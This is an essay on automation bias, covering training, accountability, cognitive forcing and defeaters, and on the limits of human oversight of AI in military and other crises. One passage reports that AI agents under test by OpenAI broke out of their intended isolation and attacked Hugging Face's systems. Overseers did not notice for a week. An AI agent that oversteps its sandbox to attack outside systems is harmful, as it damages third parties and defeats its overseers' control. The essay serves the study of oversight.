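People learn more from seeing a machine fail than from being told that it might. Two experiments from Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin, with 24 participants each, tested training based on this idea in a simulated process-control plant. In the first, published in 2008, people who had seen the diagnostic aid fail during training later checked more of the readings behind its diagnoses, though still not all the readings they should have. Those who checked least were the most likely to accept a wrong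 diagnosis.

The second experiment suggests that such training helps only with the kind of failure people have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some participants experience missed alarms during training and told the others only that failures might occur. The first group became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors. An officer who has practised with false warnings may therefore be no better prepared for a missing one. The simulated nuclear crisis did not test this, because participants who had seen the AI exaggerate one warning then faced only another exaggerated warning.

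Real failures are so rare that trainers have to stage extra ones for trainees to see, which can make trainees underestimate the machine's reliability. An operator who misreads her own instrument in 2% of cases should usually assume the error is hers when she disagrees with a machine that errs in 0.1%. If she trained with failures in 10% of cases and took that for the normal rate, she would assume the error was the machine's, and would be wrong in about 19 out of 20 disagreements. Manzey and colleagues found that failures influence people more than correct diagnoses do, which makes this mistake more likely. Trainers can reduce the risk by telling trainees the real failure rate and the circumstances in which failures happen.

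This kind of practice should work fairly well under a deadline, because people do most of the work beforehand and frightened people tend to do what they have rehearsed. But an officer may wait years for a crisis, so officers would have to repeat the training often enough to keep the habit.

### Making people answerable

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it first. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and two co-authors made students accountable for different parts of a simulated flight. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, students accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Making students accountable for tracking the target with the joystick did not help. People apparently focus on what they expect to be judged on, so an army that judges crews on speed should not expect them to check more.

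The results for professionals are less encouraging. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots, it had no significant effect, although pilots who said they felt accountable did better. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also report that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. The two reports probably concern the same pilots, so the second adds less support than it seems to. Conscientious pilots may also feel accountable and check carefully regardless of instructions, in which case the feeling is not the cause. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* mentions a hiring experiment in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs didn't help either.

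The effect of accountability also depends on what reviewers ask about a decision. If they always ask why an officer overruled the system and never why she followed it, following it is safer for her career. If they punish only those who followed a wrong output, she has a reason to reject correct ones. Observers tend to overestimate how much the user of a very capable system contributed to the result, so they may blame someone who was right to trust it. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that accountable people gave more weight to both relevant and irrelevant information.

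Feeling responsible takes no time, so people can still feel it under a short deadline, but it does not give them time to check. An officer who is answerable for a decision she had no way to examine is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### A second person

Skitka's experiment on instructions also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, a pilot handled the controls and a co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind.

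This is surprising if one expects two people to miss events independently. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If each member of a pair independently missed 31%, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events on average. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size.

But the two students weren't independent, because they saw the same aid on the same screen and each knew the other was watching. The co-pilot also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka cites earlier research by Stephen Harkins and Kate Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes as people working alone. A related simulation with professional two-person crews also found automation bias, but it had no solo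 pilots for comparison.

A second reviewer would be more useful if she saw the original evidence before she saw the machine's answer or her colleague's. Skitka didn't test this, but it follows from how shared errors seem to work. The arrangement would require more staff and a procedure for settling disagreements. It would also take time. Two people with ten minutes could examine the evidence in parallel and compare conclusions, but with one minute the second person would probably have time only to agree, as seems to have happened on the Vincennes when one officer passed another the report that an attacker was descending.

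### Judging before seeing the advice

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and short pauses to interrupt hasty judgements. Designers of AI systems call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them, in which people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it.

The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. The table compares the forcing designs with showing the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately.

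| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but left overall performance unchanged. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the designs also lowered reliance on correct suggestions, which would explain why. The averages above imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. The AI was right on three questions out of four, so a five-point loss on those nearly offsets the 19-point gain on the fourth.

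People's d′, measured as in the example of the suspicious operator, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but people seem to have become slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad, not just more suspicious, though they were still poor at it. Copying the AI every time would have given them the right ingredient in 75% of cases.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty, since the most effective designs often frustrate people. Staff may work around such a design if their organisation adopts it.

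Buçinca and colleagues also report that the benefits went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard, which was true for the complete answer. But on the simpler choice of ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy thinking and from 9% to 26% among those who don't. A later study, *AI Watchdog* (2026), provides stronger evidence of a difference. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who enjoy thinking less. The method therefore doesn't transfer reliably from choices about meals to serious professional judgements.

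The best evidence about deadlines comes from the experiment with imaginary alien patients. Hurried participants who had to answer before seeing the advice followed fewer flawed recommendations than those who saw it at once, but they took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle. An officer with eight minutes to make one decision can spare that time, but a clinician with a hundred patients would lose more than 20 minutes. In a very short emergency, a person may only have time to give the first answer. Even when there is time to reconsider, people tend to stick with their first answer when the advice that follows is better.

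### Questions and counter-evidence

A designer can also place the obstacle after the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two ways to do this. A reflection machine asks the user why she accepts the output, what else could explain the evidence, or what the system may have overlooked. A defeater gives her a specific reason for doubt. It may report that the underlying data are unreliable or show evidence for a different conclusion, such as blood results that fit another disease better than the one the system diagnosed.

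Their case for both is philosophical, and they tested neither. They expect reflection machines to be of little use when people have only seconds to decide, and they accept that any compulsory question can become a routine that users click through. Someone could write "consistent with the data" under every recommendation without reflecting. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions to counter this, but those take even more time.

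Defeaters look better suited to an emergency because they save the user a search. At Minab, a line next to the target reading "an analyst noted changes at this site in 2019" would have taken a few seconds to read. The tools that Palantir reportedly added after the strike seem to work similarly. But defeaters are alarms, and most alarms about rare errors are false. Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of cases, and a defeater appears in 80% of those and in 5% of the cases where the system is right. In 10,000 cases it will appear 575 times, and the system will be wrong in 80 of them, or 14%. Users should check the system's answer when a defeater appears. If they always reject the answer instead, they will reject 495 right answers to avoid 80 wrong ones, and if they grow tired of the defeater and stop checking, it will have no effect.

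### Planted errors

Supervisors can test whether people are paying attention by planting errors in the machine's output and removing them before they do harm. Airports do something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. This may help partly because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did.

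Planted errors also measure how well an operator catches mistakes. When a machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a supervisor learns almost nothing about whether the operator would notice. If the supervisor plants 20 errors and the operator catches 12, the estimated catch rate for errors of that kind is roughly 60%. Real errors may be harder to spot than the ones the supervisor thought of.

Planted errors may lead people to check more than is worthwhile, because checking a machine this reliable can take more effort than it saves, as in the earlier example. The extra checks make sense only to guard against a change in the error rate, which one might fear in a crisis.

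By then, supervisors would have to stop planting errors, because an officer who knows that some warnings are tests may take a real one for a test. Officers can also take a test for a real warning. In November 1979, an exercise scenario got into the live computers of the North American air-defence command and looked like a massive Soviet missile attack.

### Aids that withhold advice

Some aids could withhold the answers that are likely to be wrong, since people can't follow an answer they never see. For example, a machine might give 100 answers, ten of them wrong, with eight of the errors among the 20 answers with the lowest confidence scores. If it withholds those 20 and the operator follows the rest, she gets 78 of the other 80 right. The machine's answers were right in 12 of the 20 withheld cases, so withholding them helps only if she gets more than 60% of those cases right by herself.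 At 75% she gets 93 of the 100 right, and at 50% she gets 88, compared with 90 if she had followed every answer.

Similarly, the best policy for the radiologists hid the AI system's answer from them in many cases. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even forcing designs are built around the machine's recommendation. It proposes that people start from their own hypotheses and that the machine help them weigh the evidence for and against each one.

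Withholding advice takes none of the user's time directly, but it leaves her to handle the hardest cases without help, when she may have the least time for them. It also depends on the machine detecting when its advice would be unreliable. In an unfamiliar crisis, it might give wrong advice with high confidence, or it might withhold all advice. The display must also make clear that advice has been withheld, because people tend to take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

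### Educating officials and officers

Some writers on AI and war argue that officials who decide whether to use force should learn how AI systems work and where they fail. They suggest courses on training data and accuracy, games in which participants play American and Chinese leaders, and even commissioned fiction. They also want institutions to reward people who challenge a machine's recommendation. In response to the Iraq war inquiry, a British Ministry of Defence handbook already encourages everyone to challenge assumptions.

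There is little direct evidence for the educational part. In the nine-country survey, people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it more than people with none, although among participants who were bad at the task, knowledge was associated with better decisions about when to switch. Knowledge of AI didn't explain why the West Point cadets made fewer errors than civilians, and the trial in Pakistan can't show whether the physicians' AI training helped them.

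A general course may teach people that AI systems make mistakes but not how to recognise a mistake. In the Berlin experiments, little carried over even between two functions of the same aid. Teaching people the weaknesses of a particular system, and having them practise on its actual failures, is better supported. Kahn and colleagues recommend formal standards for what users must understand about a system before they operate it. But they also compare Airbus and Boeing and conclude that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

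A culture of challenge has the same weakness as general suspicion, because challengers improve decisions only if they are right more often when the original assessment is wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, dispute its assessment of Soviet military power, and then revised its estimates. Several of Team B's claims later turned out to be exaggerated.

### The measures compared

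| Countermeasure | Step it acts on | Evidence | Usefulness with minutes to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching people about the bias | Checking the output | Commission errors fell from 3.84 to 2.59 of six, omission errors did not fall | Some, if there is time to check |
| "Verify" label | Checking the output | No significant effect | Little |
| Practice with staged failures | Checking the output | Two small experiments found more checking, for the kind of failure practised | Good, if people practise regularly |
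| Accountability for accuracy | Effort spent on checking | Helped students, no significant effect when imposed on pilots | Uncertain, and none if checking is impossible |
| Second person | Checking the output | Pairs did no better than individuals | Little, unless both judge the evidence separately |
| Judgement before advice | Forming one's own view | Wrong suggestions followed fell from 64% to 48%, overall performance unchanged, failed in a psychiatric task | Fair for a single decision, since it took about 14 seconds more in one experiment |
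| Reflection machine | Weighing the output | Mainly a theoretical case | Poor |
| Defeater | Finding contrary evidence | Mainly a theoretical case | Promising if it is brief and rarely wrong |
| Planted errors | Staying alert between real errors | Indirect, from searches for rare targets | Only as preparation |
| Withholding uncertain advice | Receiving the output | Depends on the person beating the machine in those cases | Mixed, because the hardest cases are left to the person |
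| General education about AI | Beliefs about the machine | Mixed results from surveys, and no clear test | Only as preparation |

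## What human oversight can deliver in a crisis

Laws and military policies often rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes, including in emergencies. Most list what the overseer should be able to do but contain much less about how many decisions she will face, how long she will have for each, or how to check whether she catches errors.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed requirements for human oversight. Under Article 14, makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. High-risk uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency and dispatching ambulances. The duties start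 on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who had learned about the bias followed fewer wrong recommendations but still overlooked the events their aid had missed. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum review time and doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that governance frameworks list abilities overseers should have with little attention to whether people can realistically use them at each decision. The Act also exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't apply to most of the crises described earlier.

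The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers of American weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every situation.

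Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before development and once before the military fields them. Systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them, even though that operator will have the least time to correct them. The exempt systems still go through testing and ordinary procurement.

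The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that officials still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to drones and munitions when they should also apply it to the software that selects targets. CSIS's wider definition would still cover only software that can select and engage targets without an operator, so it might not cover a program that recommends targets to a person, like the one planners used before the Minab strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the existing categories, which could lead to dangerous lapses when the military deploys these systems.

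The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in June, worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

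Congress may put the directive's current wording into law. A bill from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would require appropriate levels of human judgement and consistent monitoring of AI-enabled autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee included similar language in its draft defence bill. A law would be harder to change than a directive, but "appropriate" would be just as flexible unless Congress defined it. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate answer to the ethical and legal concerns about autonomous weapons.

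Rules also need staff to carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors asked ten officials, each from a different military AI project, how they followed the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of these ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. But if nobody monitors a system in use, its operators may not learn that its error rate has changed.

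Two international texts are shorter and not legally binding. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration says that personnel should have enough training to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, but it doesn't specify how to measure this. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement left open how far AI may shape the warnings and assessments behind that decision, even though a president who keeps that control could still order a strike because of a false warning from an AI system.

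### What an overseer needs

In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions (which exhaustion can weaken) and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns such conditions into questions an organisation can ask before it deploys a system. Will evidence of an error be available in time? Will the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly? Will she have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and will she still be able to do something useful?

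| What she needs | How a crisis can take it away |
|---|---|
| Usable evidence | Jamming blinds the second sensor, or both screens show data from the same faulty one |
| Time | The harm occurs before she can finish a check |
| Skill | The situation is unlike any she has practised |
| Authority | Only a superior can stop the system, and she can't reach him |
| Motive | Her commanders reward speed and punish hesitation |

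A human overseer can stop an error only if evidence of it reaches her, she notices it, she understands it, she is free and willing to act, and she acts in time. Small weaknesses in these five steps compound. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. She will then stop about 59% of errors. If the evidence reaches her only 10% of the time and the other chances stay the same, she will stop fewer than 7%, and even perfect training could not raise that above 10%.

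Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a person's presence alone has no value. It may even make matters worse, because an overseer who has responsibility but no real means of preventing harm creates an illusion of control.

They also distinguish three levels of effectiveness. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. At the second, she detects its errors and decides whether to override it. At the highest, she and the machine together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI systems usually fall short of the highest level even in experiments without the pressure of a crisis, so it can't be counted on in one.

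The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from several disciplines, who tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Finding such gaps on paper is useful, but nobody has yet shown that organisations that fill in the template catch more errors.

### How many decisions people can review

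Time is the easiest of these conditions to calculate. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 decisions a day and a proper review of each takes an hour. That is 1,000 hours of work a day, so about 42 reviewers must be working at any moment. If each works 40 hours a week, the organisation needs about 175 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and illness.

| Reviewers at work at every moment | Time per decision if they review all 1,000 | Decisions per day if each gets an hour |
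|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 hour | About 1,000 |
| 10 | About 14 minutes | 240 |
| 2 | About 3 minutes | 48 |

A thousand decisions a day is a plausible number, since American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, though planners had prepared many of those in advance. The averages also assume that decisions arrive evenly through the day. If 200 arrive in one hour, ten reviewers have three minutes for each.

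Ten reviewers could spend about 14 minutes on each of the 1,000 decisions or an hour on each of 240. Suppose 50 of the decisions are wrong, and a reviewer catches 30% of errors in 14 minutes and 80% in an hour. Reviewing every decision briefly would catch 15 errors, while giving an hour each to 240 decisions picked at random would catch about ten. If software could pick 240 decisions that included 30 of the errors, the reviewers would catch 24. Selective review therefore catches more errors than brief review if the selected decisions contain at least 19 of the 50, but the other 760 decisions then go ahead without human review.

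People can also be too slow to notice that anything needs reviewing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.) According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reviewing these at ten seconds each would take one person over 190 hours.

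The seven days between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery include time spent tracing the attack to its source, so they don't measure how quickly an operator would respond to a clear alarm. People also had less reason to watch for an attack on another company because the agents were supposed to be isolated. Still, an overseer who learns of an action a week later can investigate it and limit further damage but can't prevent it.

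### Approving by habit

An overseer who has enough time to check a machine may still stop checking it. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, is known to have given six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in 1993 that the machine often paused with a cryptic error message, and that the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key, P for "proceed".

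In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped after five seconds and displayed a message that it had given no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, and kept doing so each time the machine stopped with the same message, until it suspended the treatment at the fifth pause. The patient had received a severe overdose. Operators were used to frequent malfunctions that harmed nobody, and one who was involved in an overdose later testified that she had become insensitive to them.

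The operator pressed P out of habit, but the information on the screen also supported resuming treatment, which would have been right if the patient had really received no dose. A more attentive operator would have seen the same false reading. The machine also lacked the independent hardware safeguards of earlier models, so the operator was asked to approve something she could not check.

Users of AI agents face a similar routine, since an agent may ask them to approve each command, file change or message. Mitchell and colleagues describe reports of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In research they cite, experienced software developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail if the agent departs from its plan or the tests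 miss a fault.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If ten of an agent's 500 requests are harmful, a perfect overseer approves 490, or 98%, and someone who never reads them approves all 500. A manager who looks only at the rates will see almost no difference. The manager needs to know how many of the ten harmful requests each person refused, which requires finding out which requests were harmful.

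Asking for fewer approvals may improve oversight. If an agent can read files freely but has to ask before deleting any, its user sees fewer requests, and a larger share of them deserve attention. But the designer has to predict which actions are dangerous, and a step that looks harmless may be dangerous only in combination with later ones.

### Losing the skill to take over

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators, who also have to take over when the automation fails. By then the operators may have had little recent practice, yet they need more skill than before because automation usually fails in unusual conditions.

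A 2025 colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests how quickly this might happen. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

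The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the result. The clinics performed more examinations in the later period, and the patients who had AI-free examinations may have differed from earlier ones. The AI system also dates from 2021. If AI was the cause, the doctors may have come to rely on its markings and searched the screen less thoroughly without them, rather than lost any skill. They might correct that habit faster than a real loss of skill.

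In a crisis, an adversary may jam or disable the aid, leaving the operator to manage without it. The sleep-deprived students in Berlin performed well with their aid but were at greater risk of doing badly once the researchers removed it. Regular work without the aid should help, but more errors will get through. If the aid prevents five errors in every 100 cases, handling one case in ten by hand will add one error in every 200 cases. Training in a simulator avoids these errors, but operators can practise only what its designers included.

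Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that oversight "degrades the overseer". That is probably too strong as a general rule, because an overseer who reads the evidence and learns whether she was right is practising her judgement. The conclusion does fit an overseer who mostly presses "approve". Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and designing agents to make people stop and think at important steps.

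### Should a person have the final say?

Some critics think that oversight rules can make matters worse. In 2022 Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee such algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can admit that its algorithm makes mistakes but claim that a person will catch them. Green would first require the agency to show that the algorithm is suitable and that its form of oversight works in tests, and then to let the public review this justification.

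That standard would be very hard to meet for a nuclear warning system, since nobody can test overseers in a real attack. A supporter of Green could answer that this is a good reason not to depend on overseers. But a government that already has a warning system must decide what to do with its output, and an overseer who catches a few false warnings may be better than none. Green's argument is stronger against using human supervision to justify a new system than against keeping a person to supervise an existing one.

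Elish is concerned with who takes the blame afterwards. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing the road. American accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had done too little to prevent complacency among its drivers. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

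The driver neglected her job, so blaming her was partly fair. But it was predictable from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiments that some drivers would stop watching a car that almost always drove well. If only the driver is punished, the company has less reason to change the arrangement that made her failure likely.

Others would take people out of some decisions. CSIS argues that human operators can't process the amount of data or keep up with the pace of future warfare. It also notes that most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, and that many fall from the sky or drift off course when they lose it. The argument is most convincing for defence against incoming missiles. If requiring a person's approval let through an extra 15 of every 100 missiles because some approvals came too late, but prevented half of the mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and a missed missile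 and a mistaken shot did equal harm, approval would be worthwhile only if the system would otherwise make more than 30 mistaken shots for every 100 real missiles. The system probably wouldn't make that many during a mass attack, but it might when there are many friendly aircraft and hardly any missiles.

Speed is partly a choice, especially for an attacker with a list of fixed targets. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy made fast strikes a goal. If an army chooses a pace no reviewer can match and then removes its reviewers for being slow, that does not show the reviewers were useless.

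The moral and legal case for human judgement doesn't depend on people being more accurate. The law of war forbids attackers to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. No agreed formula exists for weighing the two, and many lawyers hold that a person has to do it and answer for the result. Some people also object that a machine can't understand what it means to kill someone, so leaving the decision to it fails to respect the victim, even if it would make fewer mistakes. Their opponents can reply that the people who die because of the extra human mistakes have a moral claim too.

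An approval given in a few seconds does little to satisfy this moral case. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September 2026, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International added that faster targeting can make it hard to establish whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike. If human judgement matters, the person approving the strike needs time and evidence to exercise it. If she lacks them, she may be able to exercise it earlier, by deciding where, when and against what the machine may act.

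### What to settle before a crisis

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from two slower kinds. Developers look for patterns across many cases and may retrain the system, and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. Neither group is likely to correct a decision that somebody has to make in two minutes, but before the crisis they can decide how much will depend on that person.

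How much a human overseer can do depends mainly on the time she has. The table gives rough judgements based on the experiments and cases, not measured limits.

| Time available | What an overseer can reasonably do | What she needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Stop the machine if something is obviously wrong | A safe way to stop it, and narrow limits on what it may do |
| Minutes | Check one independent source that she has practised reading | That source, and a cautious first response |
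| Hours | Examine the original evidence and have a colleague judge it separately | Few enough decisions, and access to the evidence |
| Days | Search other records and question whether the action is needed at all | Somebody whose job is to do this |

Operators can catch a false warning if they can check it against independent data. On 3 June 1980, American warning displays showed a Soviet missile attack. Strategic Air Command told bomber crews to start their engines, but the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, and the crews soon shut the engines down. A faulty computer chip had produced the warning, and the officers could discover that it was false because they could consult the sensors without relying on the chip. An operator with five minutes has to trust that her sources are independent, but engineers can look for shared parts, software and data in advance. A second source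 may also be slower, as ground radar was in Petrov's case.

An organisation can limit its decisions to the number its reviewers have time to examine. With ten reviewers on duty at all times and an hour's work per decision, the limit is 240 a day. Extra cases have to wait, or the organisation has to find more reviewers. This works for planned strikes and other actions whose timing the organisation controls, but not for incoming missiles or emergency calls, where refusing to look at a case is itself a harmful decision. Because a limit is easy to abandon under pressure, someone outside the unit that wants the extra decisions should have to approve any increase.

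If an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, people can often justify a minor precaution that they can undo, and it gives them time to learn more. A bank can hold a payment, and a hospital can prepare an operating theatre before anyone confirms a diagnosis. The bomber crews who started their engines in 1980 could turn them off again, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. In a military crisis, an adversary may mistake even a reversible precaution for preparations to attack and respond in kind, so planners should choose steps that are difficult to misread as well as easy to reverse.

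**Required delays.** American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day. A required delay can similarly pause action on a machine's recommendation. In the earlier checking example, once a crisis had raised the machine's error rate to 10%, a check saved 80 on average, or 75 after subtracting its own cost. If each minute of waiting does harm worth 4, a delay of nearly 20 minutes is still worthwhile, provided the check can be finished in that time, but if each minute does harm worth 100, even one minute is too long. A delay achieves nothing if people simply wait for it to end, so it should come with a specific task, such as obtaining a recent photograph of the target.

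**Authority to refuse.** Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for trained operators to turn a weapon's functions on and off. Besides knowing these procedures, an officer needs to know that she may refuse when she has doubts but no proof, and that her superiors won't punish a reasonable refusal that turns out to be wrong. Superiors can show this in exercises by including cases in which refusing is the right answer and praising the people who refuse in them.

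An overseer with this authority can also do great harm by stopping a correct response. The officer who told the radar operators not to worry on the morning of Pearl Harbor in effect did this. An organisation can reduce the danger by letting one person pause an irreversible action but requiring her to pass the warning on. It also has to decide what happens after she stops the machine. If stopping it leaves a ship undefended, she has good reason to hesitate, so the designers should first give her another way to defend the ship.
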